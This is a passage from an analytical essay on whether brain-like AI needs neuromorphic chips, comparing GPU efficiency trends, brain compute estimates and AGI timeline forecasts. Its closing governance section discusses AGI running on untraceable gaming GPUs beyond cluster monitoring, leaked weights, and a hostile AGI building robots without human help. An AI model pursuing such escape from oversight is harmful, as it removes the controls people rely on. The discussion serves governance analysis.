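Yan and colleagues' energy comparison is evidence that the idea of spiking networks has weaknesses. Most of their spiking networks used more energy than quantised ones, even on modelled hardware that skips silent neurons. Better hardware could reduce the energy needed to send spikes, but a spike count would still be an inefficient way to represent a number.

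If an idea is good but held back by unsuitable hardware, it should still show promise in small experiments, where speed matters less. Convolutional networks, for example, recognised handwritten digits long before GPUs made large versions practical. Spiking networks have a mixed record. In NeuroBench's test of predicting a monkey's movements, a spiking network matched a conventional one while using far fewer operations. But on image tasks, the most accurate spiking networks increasingly resemble quantised conventional networks.

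For still images and text, the weak results therefore seem to come mostly from the idea itself, at least in the form researchers have tried. For networks with very rare spikes, feedback loops and constant learning, the hardware lottery remains a plausible explanation, because nobody has been able to train such networks at large scale.

### How fast GPUs are catching up

A neuromorphic chip also has to stay ahead of GPUs that keep improving. Epoch AI puts the improvement in AI hardware's energy efficiency at roughly 40% a year. At that rate, GPUs would cancel a tenfold advantage in:

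log 10 ÷ log 1.4 = 6.8 years

Epoch AI's detailed analysis, *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), came out before figures for the Blackwell generation were settled. It lists the H100 at 1.4 trillion 16-bit operations per second per watt. The B200, which NVIDIA announced two years after the H100, is rated at 2.25 trillion, an improvement of about 27% a year, not counting any gain from using fewer bits.

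| Neuromorphic advantage | Years to cancel at 40% a year | Years to cancel at 27% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2.1 | 2.9 |
| 10 times | 6.8 | 9.6 |
| 100 times | 13.7 | 19.3 |

Loihi 2's measured advantage over a Jetson in generating text is close to twofold. GPUs would catch up in about the time it takes to develop a successor. A hundredfold advantage would last much longer, but researchers have measured gains of that size only on small or unusually favourable tasks.

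The calculation assumes that the neuromorphic chip doesn't improve, and Loihi 2 hasn't since 2021. A new version could benefit from many of the same manufacturing advances as a GPU. GPU progress may also slow. Hennessy thinks that the first decade of specialised AI chips is nearly over and that designers have made most of the easy gains.

Software and model design have recently saved more energy than new chips have. Google reported that the energy used per AI query fell 33-fold in one year, according to Ars Technica's *Google says it dropped the energy cost of AI queries by 33x* (2025). A 40% improvement in hardware would explain only a small part of that drop. Developers could get some of these savings on a new kind of chip, but only by adapting the software.

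Meanwhile, companies are buying much more computing capacity. Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) estimates that the combined computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. At the current rate, the computing power sold each quarter would grow tenfold in two and a half years. This growth lets developers run inefficient models that were impractical before, though it doesn't reduce the energy needed for each calculation.

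Capacity to run AI agents grew by a factor of 4.6 in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew by a factor of 2.6, according to Epoch AI's *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* (2026). The agent measure also accounts for memory and communication between chips, as Epoch AI's *AI chips* explains. Mainstream chips are therefore improving quickly in the areas where neuromorphic designers hoped to have an advantage.

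### Brain-like features without spikes

Mainstream AI has also adopted several features that people associate with brains, including low precision. According to Epoch AI's *AI chip sales*, developers now widely use 8-bit numbers to run models, and major laboratories also use them for training. Biological synapses seem to have a precision of about five bits or less.

Chip designers have also moved memory closer to the processor. Hennessy says high-bandwidth memory has 15 times the bandwidth per channel of ordinary memory modules and uses a quarter of the power per access. Even so, between the second and seventh versions of Google's TPU, memory bandwidth rose only 12-fold, from 600 to 7,370 gigabytes a second, while peak 16-bit arithmetic speed rose 50-fold. The newer chip has to do about 310 operations per byte fetched to reach full speed, compared with 77 for the older one, so it depends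 more on large batches.

Many language models use only part of their network at a time. A mixture-of-experts model divides some layers into blocks called experts, and a small routing network chooses a few of them for each token. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, for example, has about 117 billion parameters but uses only about 5 billion for each token. GPUs handle this kind of sparsity much better than scattered spikes because each expert is still a dense matrix.

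Hennessy describes the benefit as the accuracy of a larger model with the compute of a smaller one, though because of overheads, compute falls less than the number of active parameters. All the experts also have to stay in memory, even those a given token doesn't use.

These changes remove much of the efficiency advantage that a neuromorphic chip would otherwise have, but none of them gives each unit a voltage that persists over time or lets each connection learn by itself.

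### Investment, products and promises

Public funding for shared neuromorphic hardware has been modest. In 2024, the US National Science Foundation gave $4 million to THOR, a network that offers researchers access to neuromorphic machines, according to the University of Texas at San Antonio. Private investors have invested much more. In December 2025, Unconventional AI, a start-up that wants to build brain-inspired computers for AI, announced $475 million in seed funding before it had a product.

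Intel has delivered Hala Point to Sandia, but Loihi 2 is still a research chip. IBM has demonstrated language models on NorthPole. SpiNNcloud, a company in Dresden, sells machines based on SpiNNaker2. The products closest to ordinary commercial use are small chips for sensors, where low power matters most and the networks fit in local memory.

Analogue in-memory computing is further from the market. *In-Sensor-Memory Computing for Post-Von Neumann Intelligence* places fully analogue designs that combine sensing and computing at level 4 or 5 on the nine-level technology readiness scale. At these levels, engineers have tested components but have not demonstrated a finished product. The main obstacles are drift and differences between devices.

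The same review cites the consultancy Yole Group's estimate that the market for neuromorphic sensing and computing was worth $28 million in 2024. Spending on components for mainstream AI chips that year was about $22 billion, nearly 800 times as much. Yole expects the neuromorphic market to reach $822 million by 2029, which would require it to almost double every year, and $8.3 billion by 2034. Such predictions deserve caution, because an earlier forecast cited by Kudithipudi and colleagues put the market for neuromorphic chips alone at $557 million by 2026.

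In *The road to commercial success for neuromorphic technologies*, Muir and Sheik (2025) acknowledge "several false starts" but think widespread commercial use is now within reach. Both work for SynSense, which sells neuromorphic chips. They point to the spread of gradient-based training and to digital designs that are easier to use than analogue ones. These are good reasons to expect more sensor products, but use in data centres would also require chips with much larger memories and a model that GPUs can't run more cheaply.

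## What the hardware gap means for the timing of AGI

The argument that hardware will delay AGI has three premises:

1. AGI needs a brain-like architecture.
2. That architecture is too demanding for GPUs.
3. Chips that could run it are years away.

If all three are true, AGI can't arrive before the chips do. If one is false, a different conclusion follows.

| False premise | What follows |
|---|---|
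| AGI needs a brain-like architecture | Conventional networks could reach AGI first, and the hardware gap would delay only brain-like models |
| The architecture is too demanding for GPUs | AGI waits until somebody finds the right algorithm, and could then spread quickly because the hardware already exists |
| Suitable chips are years away | AGI waits for hardware, but not for long |

"Brain-like" also has to mean the same thing in the first two premises. If it means simulating individual spiking neurons, GPUs do run it poorly, but few researchers think AGI requires that. If it means using the brain's learning method, more researchers would agree that AGI needs it, but such a method might run well on a GPU.

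### Two researchers who expect brain-like AGI

Byrnes and Cannell both expect AGI to resemble the brain, but neither thinks its arrival depends on neuromorphic chips. Byrnes expects researchers to discover the brain's learning algorithm and program it directly, without simulating neurons.

Cannell uses "brain-like" more broadly. *Brain Efficiency* describes deep learning as successful reverse engineering of the brain. It predicts that AGI will use computation and data much as brains do, and will need something like an upbringing. Conventional networks on GPUs already meet part of that description.

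Cannell expects GPUs to stop improving because chip designers face a series of barriers, each of which leaves fewer kinds of chip that can still get better. The first barrier halted progress in processors that do one thing at a time. He expects the next, the end of gains in energy efficiency, to do the same to GPUs and leave neuromorphic designs as the main way forward. But he thinks AGI will probably already be running on GPUs when advanced neuromorphic hardware arrives, so the new chips would make AGI cheaper without affecting when it first appears.

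Deep learning advanced on existing hardware before specialized chips were widely used for it. AlexNet ran on GPUs in 2012, and Google's first TPU, a chip designed for neural networks, followed in 2016.

### What conventional AI has achieved

The best evidence against the first premise is what conventional networks can already do. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, as *Understanding AI* reported that month in "An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem". Claude is a conventional network and doesn't run on neuromorphic chips. The proof is written in Lean, which lets a computer check every step. Lean's community certified it as correct the next day in "Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis",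 and Michael Rubinstein's "Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis" reports further computer checks that confirmed it.

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes wrote in 2023 that he was "quite confident" that AI as good at science as John von Neumann would need important new ideas. He thought people's main advantage over AI was their ability to work out how to do things they didn't yet know how to do. Proving a theorem that mathematicians had failed to prove for more than 160 years is a clear example of that ability.

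The proof doesn't show that AGI has arrived. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's "Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis" (2026), Alpöge says he guided the approach until Claude got ahead of him near the end. Mathematics is unusual because a computer can check the answer. Scientists also choose problems, run experiments and keep learning for decades, and Byrnes could still argue that conventional networks will fall short at those tasks. But it's now much harder to argue that original research requires brain-like hardware.

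In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano, whom Byrnes quotes, observed that a program with a "brain" much smaller than an insect's can play chess better than any person. Byrnes guesses that a superhuman chess network has fewer than 50 million parameters, while a honey bee has perhaps a billion synapses. Christiano thought that science makes better use of the human brain than chess does, but that nobody knew how much better. A system designed for science might therefore need far less computation than a brain.

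Whether AGI has already arrived depends partly on the definition. In September 2026, TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* reported that NVIDIA's chief executive had announced its arrival for the second time that year. If AGI has to handle nearly all intellectual work, a few spectacular results don't show that it has arrived.

### Dettmers and Fu on the limits of GPUs

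Tim Dettmers makes a different argument about hardware, which also applies to conventional AI. His December 2025 post, *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, examines AGI from the perspective of "the physical reality of computation". In a passage reproduced in *Quoting Tim Dettmers* (2025), he complains that most people who think about AGI treat hardware improvement as abstract, when "computation is physical".

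The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), an interview with Dettmers and the computer scientist Dan Fu, covers the argument's main points: moving data between memory and processor limits progress, each further gain takes more resources than the last, and GPUs will not improve meaningfully from here.

Some evidence supports Dettmers on the chips themselves. *The Reticle Limit* (Anderson, 2026) examined a 30-fold improvement advertised for one generation of AI chips. Without a one-time accounting trick, the improvement was about 18-fold, and the hardware itself improved by only 47%. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* forecasts that GPUs built from today's kind of transistor will stop improving between 2027 and 2035, at 10^14 to 10^15 FLOP/s for 32-bit numbers. A B200 already reaches 7.5 × 10^13, which leaves room for a 1.3- to 13-fold improvement.

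That forecast covers one GPU doing one kind of arithmetic. Developers can also gain performance by using fewer bits per number, buying more GPUs or writing better software. Memory bandwidth, which matters most to Dettmers's argument, is also still improving. Rubin, the generation after the B200, has nearly three times as much.

Fu answered within days in a post called *Yes, AGI Can Happen*, summarised in Together AI's *Research POV* (2025). Fu leads the team that writes low-level GPU programs at Together AI, which sells computing for AI. Fu pointed out that the best training runs of the time often used only about 20% of their GPUs' rated speed, and that chips running finished models often used less than 10%. Fu added that the models of 2025 had trained on older hardware, so the effects of clusters with more than 100,000 of the latest GPUs had yet to appear.

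By Fu's figures, using all of a chip's rated speed instead of 20% would make training five times faster, and using all of it instead of under 10% would make running a model more than ten times faster. These are upper limits, and real programs would gain less. Training with 4-bit numbers, which Fu also recommends, would raise the rated speed.

Fu and Dettmers are partly describing the same problem. A GPU that runs a model for a few users spends most of its time fetching weights, so its low utilisation results from the data movement that Dettmers emphasises. Better software can fetch each weight less often or make it smaller, so Fu is right that there was still room for improvement. But software can't remove the traffic altogether, and a physical limit explains much of the waste, as Dettmers argues.

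Fu's argument about the timing of AGI has held up better than Dettmers's so far. Conventional AI advanced a long way in the year after their two posts, and new GPUs with more bandwidth reached the market. Dettmers could still be right about what happens after the remaining gains run out. The two disagree less about usefulness than the titles of their posts imply. On the podcast, Fu said that AI agents could already help with the hardest GPU programming, and Dettmers advised people to use agents or be left behind.

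Neither post is mainly about spiking networks. In a comment on Dettmers's post, Dirk Bruere objected that it doesn't discuss analogue hardware such as memristors, which can do arithmetic inside the memory. This is a good objection, because if data movement limits GPUs, that is a reason to build chips that move less data. Dettmers would also have to rule out those chips to show that AGI will never happen.

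### A million GPUs and 700 megawatts

Dettmers's 2015 estimate of 10^21 FLOP/s for a human brain is the usual basis for calling brain-like AI too demanding. An H100 GPU does about 10^15 FLOP/s at 16 bits and draws up to 700 watts:

10^21 ÷ 10^15 = 1,000,000 GPUs

1,000,000 × 700 W = 700 MW

The largest AI data centre operating in September 2026, Colossus 2, had an estimated 946 megawatts of power for its computing equipment, according to Epoch AI's "Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026". The chips alone would therefore fit within its power supply, but the processors, network equipment and cooling around them would need additional power. If GPUs account for about 40% of a site's power, the whole site would draw about 1,750 megawatts. Using B200s would reduce the power for the chips to about 440 megawatts.

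A single site now has a rated speed close even to the number that once made Dettmers doubt that machines would overtake people this century.

The calculation doesn't show that such a machine would work, because it uses peak speed. Asterisk's *Moore’s law may be coming to an end* gives the computation available for training a model as:

training time × number of processors × peak speed × utilisation rate

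Utilisation, the share of a machine's peak speed that a program achieves, can be very low for brain-like models. CerebroSim, the simulation with as many neurons as a human brain, reached about 1% of its machine's rated speed. The table shows how many H100s would be needed to match three estimates of the brain's computing power at different levels of utilisation, and how much electricity the chips would draw.

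| Estimate for the brain | At 100% | At 20% | At 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^15 FLOP/s | 1 GPU, 0.7 kW | 5 GPUs, 3.5 kW | 100 GPUs, 70 kW |
| 10^17 FLOP/s | 100 GPUs, 70 kW | 500 GPUs, 350 kW | 10,000 GPUs, 7 MW |
| 10^21 FLOP/s | 1 million GPUs, 700 MW | 5 million GPUs, 3.5 GW | 100 million GPUs, 70 GW |

The choice of estimate makes a millionfold difference, compared with a hundredfold for poor utilisation. At 10^21 FLOP/s and 1% utilisation, the second premise is clearly true, but at 10^17 FLOP/s it is false for any large AI company, even at 1% utilisation.

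Besides processing speed, a brain-like model needs enough memory for its synapses, and signals have to cross between chips in time for the next step. Adding GPUs can make each step slower, so a machine could have enough rated FLOP/s and still run the model far below human speed.

### Byrnes's bet on one gaming GPU

Byrnes expects AGI to need far less hardware than any of this. In a 2023 post, he gave a 75% chance that a single high-end gaming PC from that year, with one RTX 4090, could run human-level AGI at human speed. He gave an 85% chance that a 2033 gaming PC could run it at a fifth of human speed or faster. Both forecasts assume an AGI that matches von Neumann in science and has had about three years of improvements, so the first version could need much more hardware.

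Byrnes isn't worried about memory bandwidth. He estimated that an adult brain stores at most about 10 gigabytes of information, and the RTX 4090 can read 1,000 gigabytes a second, so the GPU could go through all of it 100 times a second. A person probably uses only a small part of it at any moment. Byrnes points out that people often need a reminder before they notice that a painting resembles a drawing from their schooldays, whereas they would notice at once if their brains searched their whole memory several times a second.

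This argument became weaker in 2024, when Byrnes raised his upper limit to about 100 gigabytes. An RTX 4090 has only 24 gigabytes of memory, and even if all 100 fit, the GPU could read them only ten times a second. Byrnes nevertheless kept his original probabilities. The lower part of his range still fits on the card, but his 75% probability that a single card is enough now looks high.

He listed the ways in which he could be wrong by a factor of a thousand or more, with the likeliest first:

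- Researchers might miss a principle that makes the brain's computation much cheaper, and make up for it with more hardware.
- Something that he or everyone else has overlooked might matter.
- His memory estimate might be badly wrong, so that AGI would need 10 to 100 terabytes.
- Researchers might find a needlessly complicated algorithm and fail to simplify it.

If the third were true, the model would fill between 56 and 556 B200s. That would be far too expensive for a gamer, but many companies could afford it.

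Cannell thinks that training an AGI would take about 1,000 GPUs, because of memory rather than arithmetic. Byrnes lowered his probabilities slightly after reading Cannell's criticism. When Byrnes wrote, the median of 108 forecasts on the site Metaculus was that human-level AGI would need 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s five years after its first demonstration, thousands of times his figure. About 130 B200s could supply that at their rated speed, or 670 at 20% utilisation. The Metaculus test for AGI was less demanding than Byrnes's, and he suggested that a very large conventional model might pass it by brute force, which would explain some of the difference.

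Byrnes, Cannell and the Metaculus forecasters therefore disagree about whether AGI would need one GPU or several hundred to a thousand. A lack of neuromorphic chips would not delay AGI under any of these estimates.

### The lifetime anchor

A brain-like AGI would also need training. In a 2020 draft report on AI timelines, the researcher Ajeya Cotra used the brain to estimate the cost. A person takes about 30 years, or 10^9 seconds, to grow up and learn a profession. If the brain does the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP/s, one such lifetime takes:

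10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP

Cotra called this estimate the "lifetime anchor". She estimated that this much computation cost about $10 million in 2019. A thousand B200s running at 20% of their rated 16-bit speed would take about 26 days to do it.

Cotra then multiplied the total by a factor centred on 1,000, because human inventions tend to be less efficient than their biological counterparts. That gives about 10^27 FLOP, or eight and a half months on 100,000 B200s at the same utilisation. She gave the lifetime anchor only 5% of the weight in her overall forecast, because deep learning seemed to need much more data than a person does, and because somebody could already have trained such an AI if 10^24 FLOP were enough.

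Byrnes replied in 2021 that neither reason applies if the brain uses a different, undiscovered learning algorithm. Such an algorithm could learn from as little data as a person needs, and nobody could have run it without knowing what it was. He also rejected the factor of 1,000. Carlsmith's estimate already converts the work of neurons into computer operations, so adding a penalty for using a computer would count the same inefficiency twice. Byrnes expected a program that runs the algorithm directly to need less computation than the brain estimate implies.

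On these assumptions, he thought it plausible (a probability above 25%) that AI able to transform the world could arrive within ten years of the algorithm's discovery and cost under $10 million to train. He didn't claim that the assumptions were true.

Engineering would take up much of the ten years. It took seven years to get from AlexNet to GPT-2, OpenAI's billion-parameter language model of 2019. Byrnes guessed that the engineering for a brain-like algorithm would take three to six years, since companies already have large clusters and people who know how to use them.

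The rest would depend on how fast the model can learn. Byrnes suggested that a model might get through 30 years of experience in 140 days, which would mean running about 80 times faster than real time. The GPU simulation of the cortical microcircuit can't go much more than ten times faster than real time, and at that speed the same experience would take three years. This is the clearest way in which GPUs' problems with brain-like models could delay AGI, even if the total amount of computation is small.

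Copies of the model might avoid this by learning different things at once. In a discussion of Byrnes's argument, a commenter pointed out that conventional systems already combine the experience of thousands of copies. Animals can't split and merge their brains, so their slow upbringing is no evidence that a brain-like program would have to learn the same way. Byrnes agreed that copies would help, but he didn't know whether they would cut the 30 years to 15 or to two. Some things have to be learned in order, such as multiplication before advanced algebra.

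### Would the chips arrive in time?

The third premise is the most secure. As of late 2026, nobody has found a model worth running on a neuromorphic chip. If researchers do find one, a digital chip might then take three to five years to reach data centres, and one based on new materials could take much longer.

AI could shorten the wait for neuromorphic chips. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* describes a feedback loop in which AI designs better chips, which then run better AI. In a second loop, AI and robots build more chips. Progress would eventually reach physical limits, and regulation or diminishing returns could slow it much earlier. But AI that could greatly speed up chip design would already be close to AGI in many respects and would run on ordinary hardware, so these advances would be more likely to bring neuromorphic chips after AGI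 than before it.

Anyone who relies on both the second and third premises also faces a practical difficulty. If GPUs can't run brain-like models well, researchers will struggle to find out which designs work, and chipmakers won't know what to build. That could delay brain-like AI by much more than five years. It would also delay AGI, but only if conventional networks didn't get there first.

### Current forecasts

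The "Q3.5 Timelines Update" of November 2026, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, gives a unanimous view that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down a great deal. It also gives a 35% to 65% chance that, before 2028, AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks, which is a higher bar than AGI as defined here.

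The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In "AI researchers debate what we should do next", a debate Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029, in which AI would improve AI faster and faster until it was better than any human expert. Erdil's median date for full automation, which is also a higher bar than AGI, was 2040.

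Neither forecast depends on neuromorphic hardware. The AI Futures Project's main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one laboratory, and the laboratory's AI runs on conventional chips.

The hardware gap could matter more if AGI arrives later. If researchers found a suitable brain-like model today, digital neuromorphic chips for it might reach data centres between late 2029 and late 2031, too late to matter under the AI Futures Project's forecast. By Erdil's median date, developers could have built several generations of such chips, and perhaps some based on new materials. A person who expects AGI in the 2040s therefore has more reason to follow neuromorphic research than one who expects it in 2027.

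### Whole brain emulation

The delay argument fits whole brain emulation much better than other routes to AGI. Whole brain emulation means copying a particular brain into a computer in enough detail that the copy behaves like the original. It requires a brain-like architecture by definition, and its developers couldn't replace the neurons with a simpler algorithm unless they understood what the neurons do. A reader commenting under *Comments on “The Singularity is Nowhere Near”* makes this point, saying that Dettmers's earlier analysis becomes "a lot more reasonable" if it is about emulation instead of AGI.

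The mouse-cortex simulation on Fugaku supports the comment. Simulating a human brain with equally detailed neurons would take about 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, twice Dettmers's figure. That would require two million H100s running at full speed, drawing 1.4 gigawatts for the chips alone, or ten million at 20% utilisation, so better hardware would clearly help.

But the main obstacle to emulation is missing data about the brain, not hardware. CerebroSim already has as many neurons as a human brain but lacks a real brain's wiring, and Zanichelli and colleagues consider such missing data the more fundamental barrier. They put the cost of mapping a human brain at $8.6 trillion. For that to drop to $1 billion, the cost per neuron would have to fall 8,600-fold, which would take about 26 years if it halved every two years.

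Neuromorphic chips would not speed up the mapping. Emulation therefore looks unlikely to be the first route to AGI unless AI progress is much slower than either forecast above.

### What one GPU would mean for governance

The amount of hardware that AGI needs also affects whether anyone can control it. Some proposals for governing AI rely on monitoring large computing clusters, which are expensive, use a lot of power and are hard to hide. Byrnes argues in his post that such monitoring would do little to restrain AGI if it could run on a gaming PC. About 130,000 RTX 4090 graphics cards had apparently been sold by early 2023, mostly to individuals.

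Limits on training might not help much either. Raising a 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much brain computation as one year of that engineer's work. Byrnes cites an estimate by Holden Karnofsky that for conventional AI, the ratio of training computation to a year of work might be several hundred million. If the ratio for brain-like AGI were closer to 20, people could also train one from scratch on untraceable hardware. Even if Karnofsky's ratio is right, Byrnes expects the trained weights to leak eventually, and many people could then afford to modify them.

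One of the two objections Byrnes considers is that large companies would always have more powerful AGIs than individuals, and could use them for protection. He replies that governments and institutions already fail to stop some dangerous research, although they employ plenty of capable people. If one human-level AGI could create a pandemic, smarter ones elsewhere might not prevent it.

The other objection is that the first AGI will probably be so inefficient that it needs one of the world's largest clusters. Byrnes isn't sure of that, because most experiments happen on small machines and a university group or start-up might find the algorithm first. The objection still has some force, because his 75% forecast allows three years of improvements, during which control over large clusters could matter a great deal.

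Conventional models already show how quickly software can lower hardware requirements. *dlab Open Source Week* (Dettmers, 2026) describes software that runs a 125-billion-parameter language model on a single GPU with 24 gigabytes of memory, and a 550-billion-parameter model on a MacBook with 128 gigabytes. Fitting the whole 125-billion-parameter model in the GPU's memory would leave about 1.5 bits per parameter. Neither model is an AGI, but a rule that covered only large clusters would miss people who run models like these at home.

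Byrnes also uses his estimate to challenge a common argument for building AGI sooner. The argument is that an earlier discovery is safer because fewer chips exist to run the new algorithm. A later one could come during a "compute overhang", when so many suitable chips are already in use that AGI spreads before governments can react. Byrnes answers that if one gaming GPU is enough to run AGI, the overhang already exists.

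The hardware requirement also affects whether a hostile AGI would need people. Byrnes imagines one that controls a robot and uses it to build more robots from salvaged parts. This scenario is more believable if a single GPU can control each robot than if each robot needs a share of a data centre with thousands of GPUs.

If AGI did turn out to need specialised neuromorphic chips, governments could track them from the first production run, which is no longer possible for gaming GPUs. A small number of companies would make the chips, and no large stock of them would already be in people's homes.
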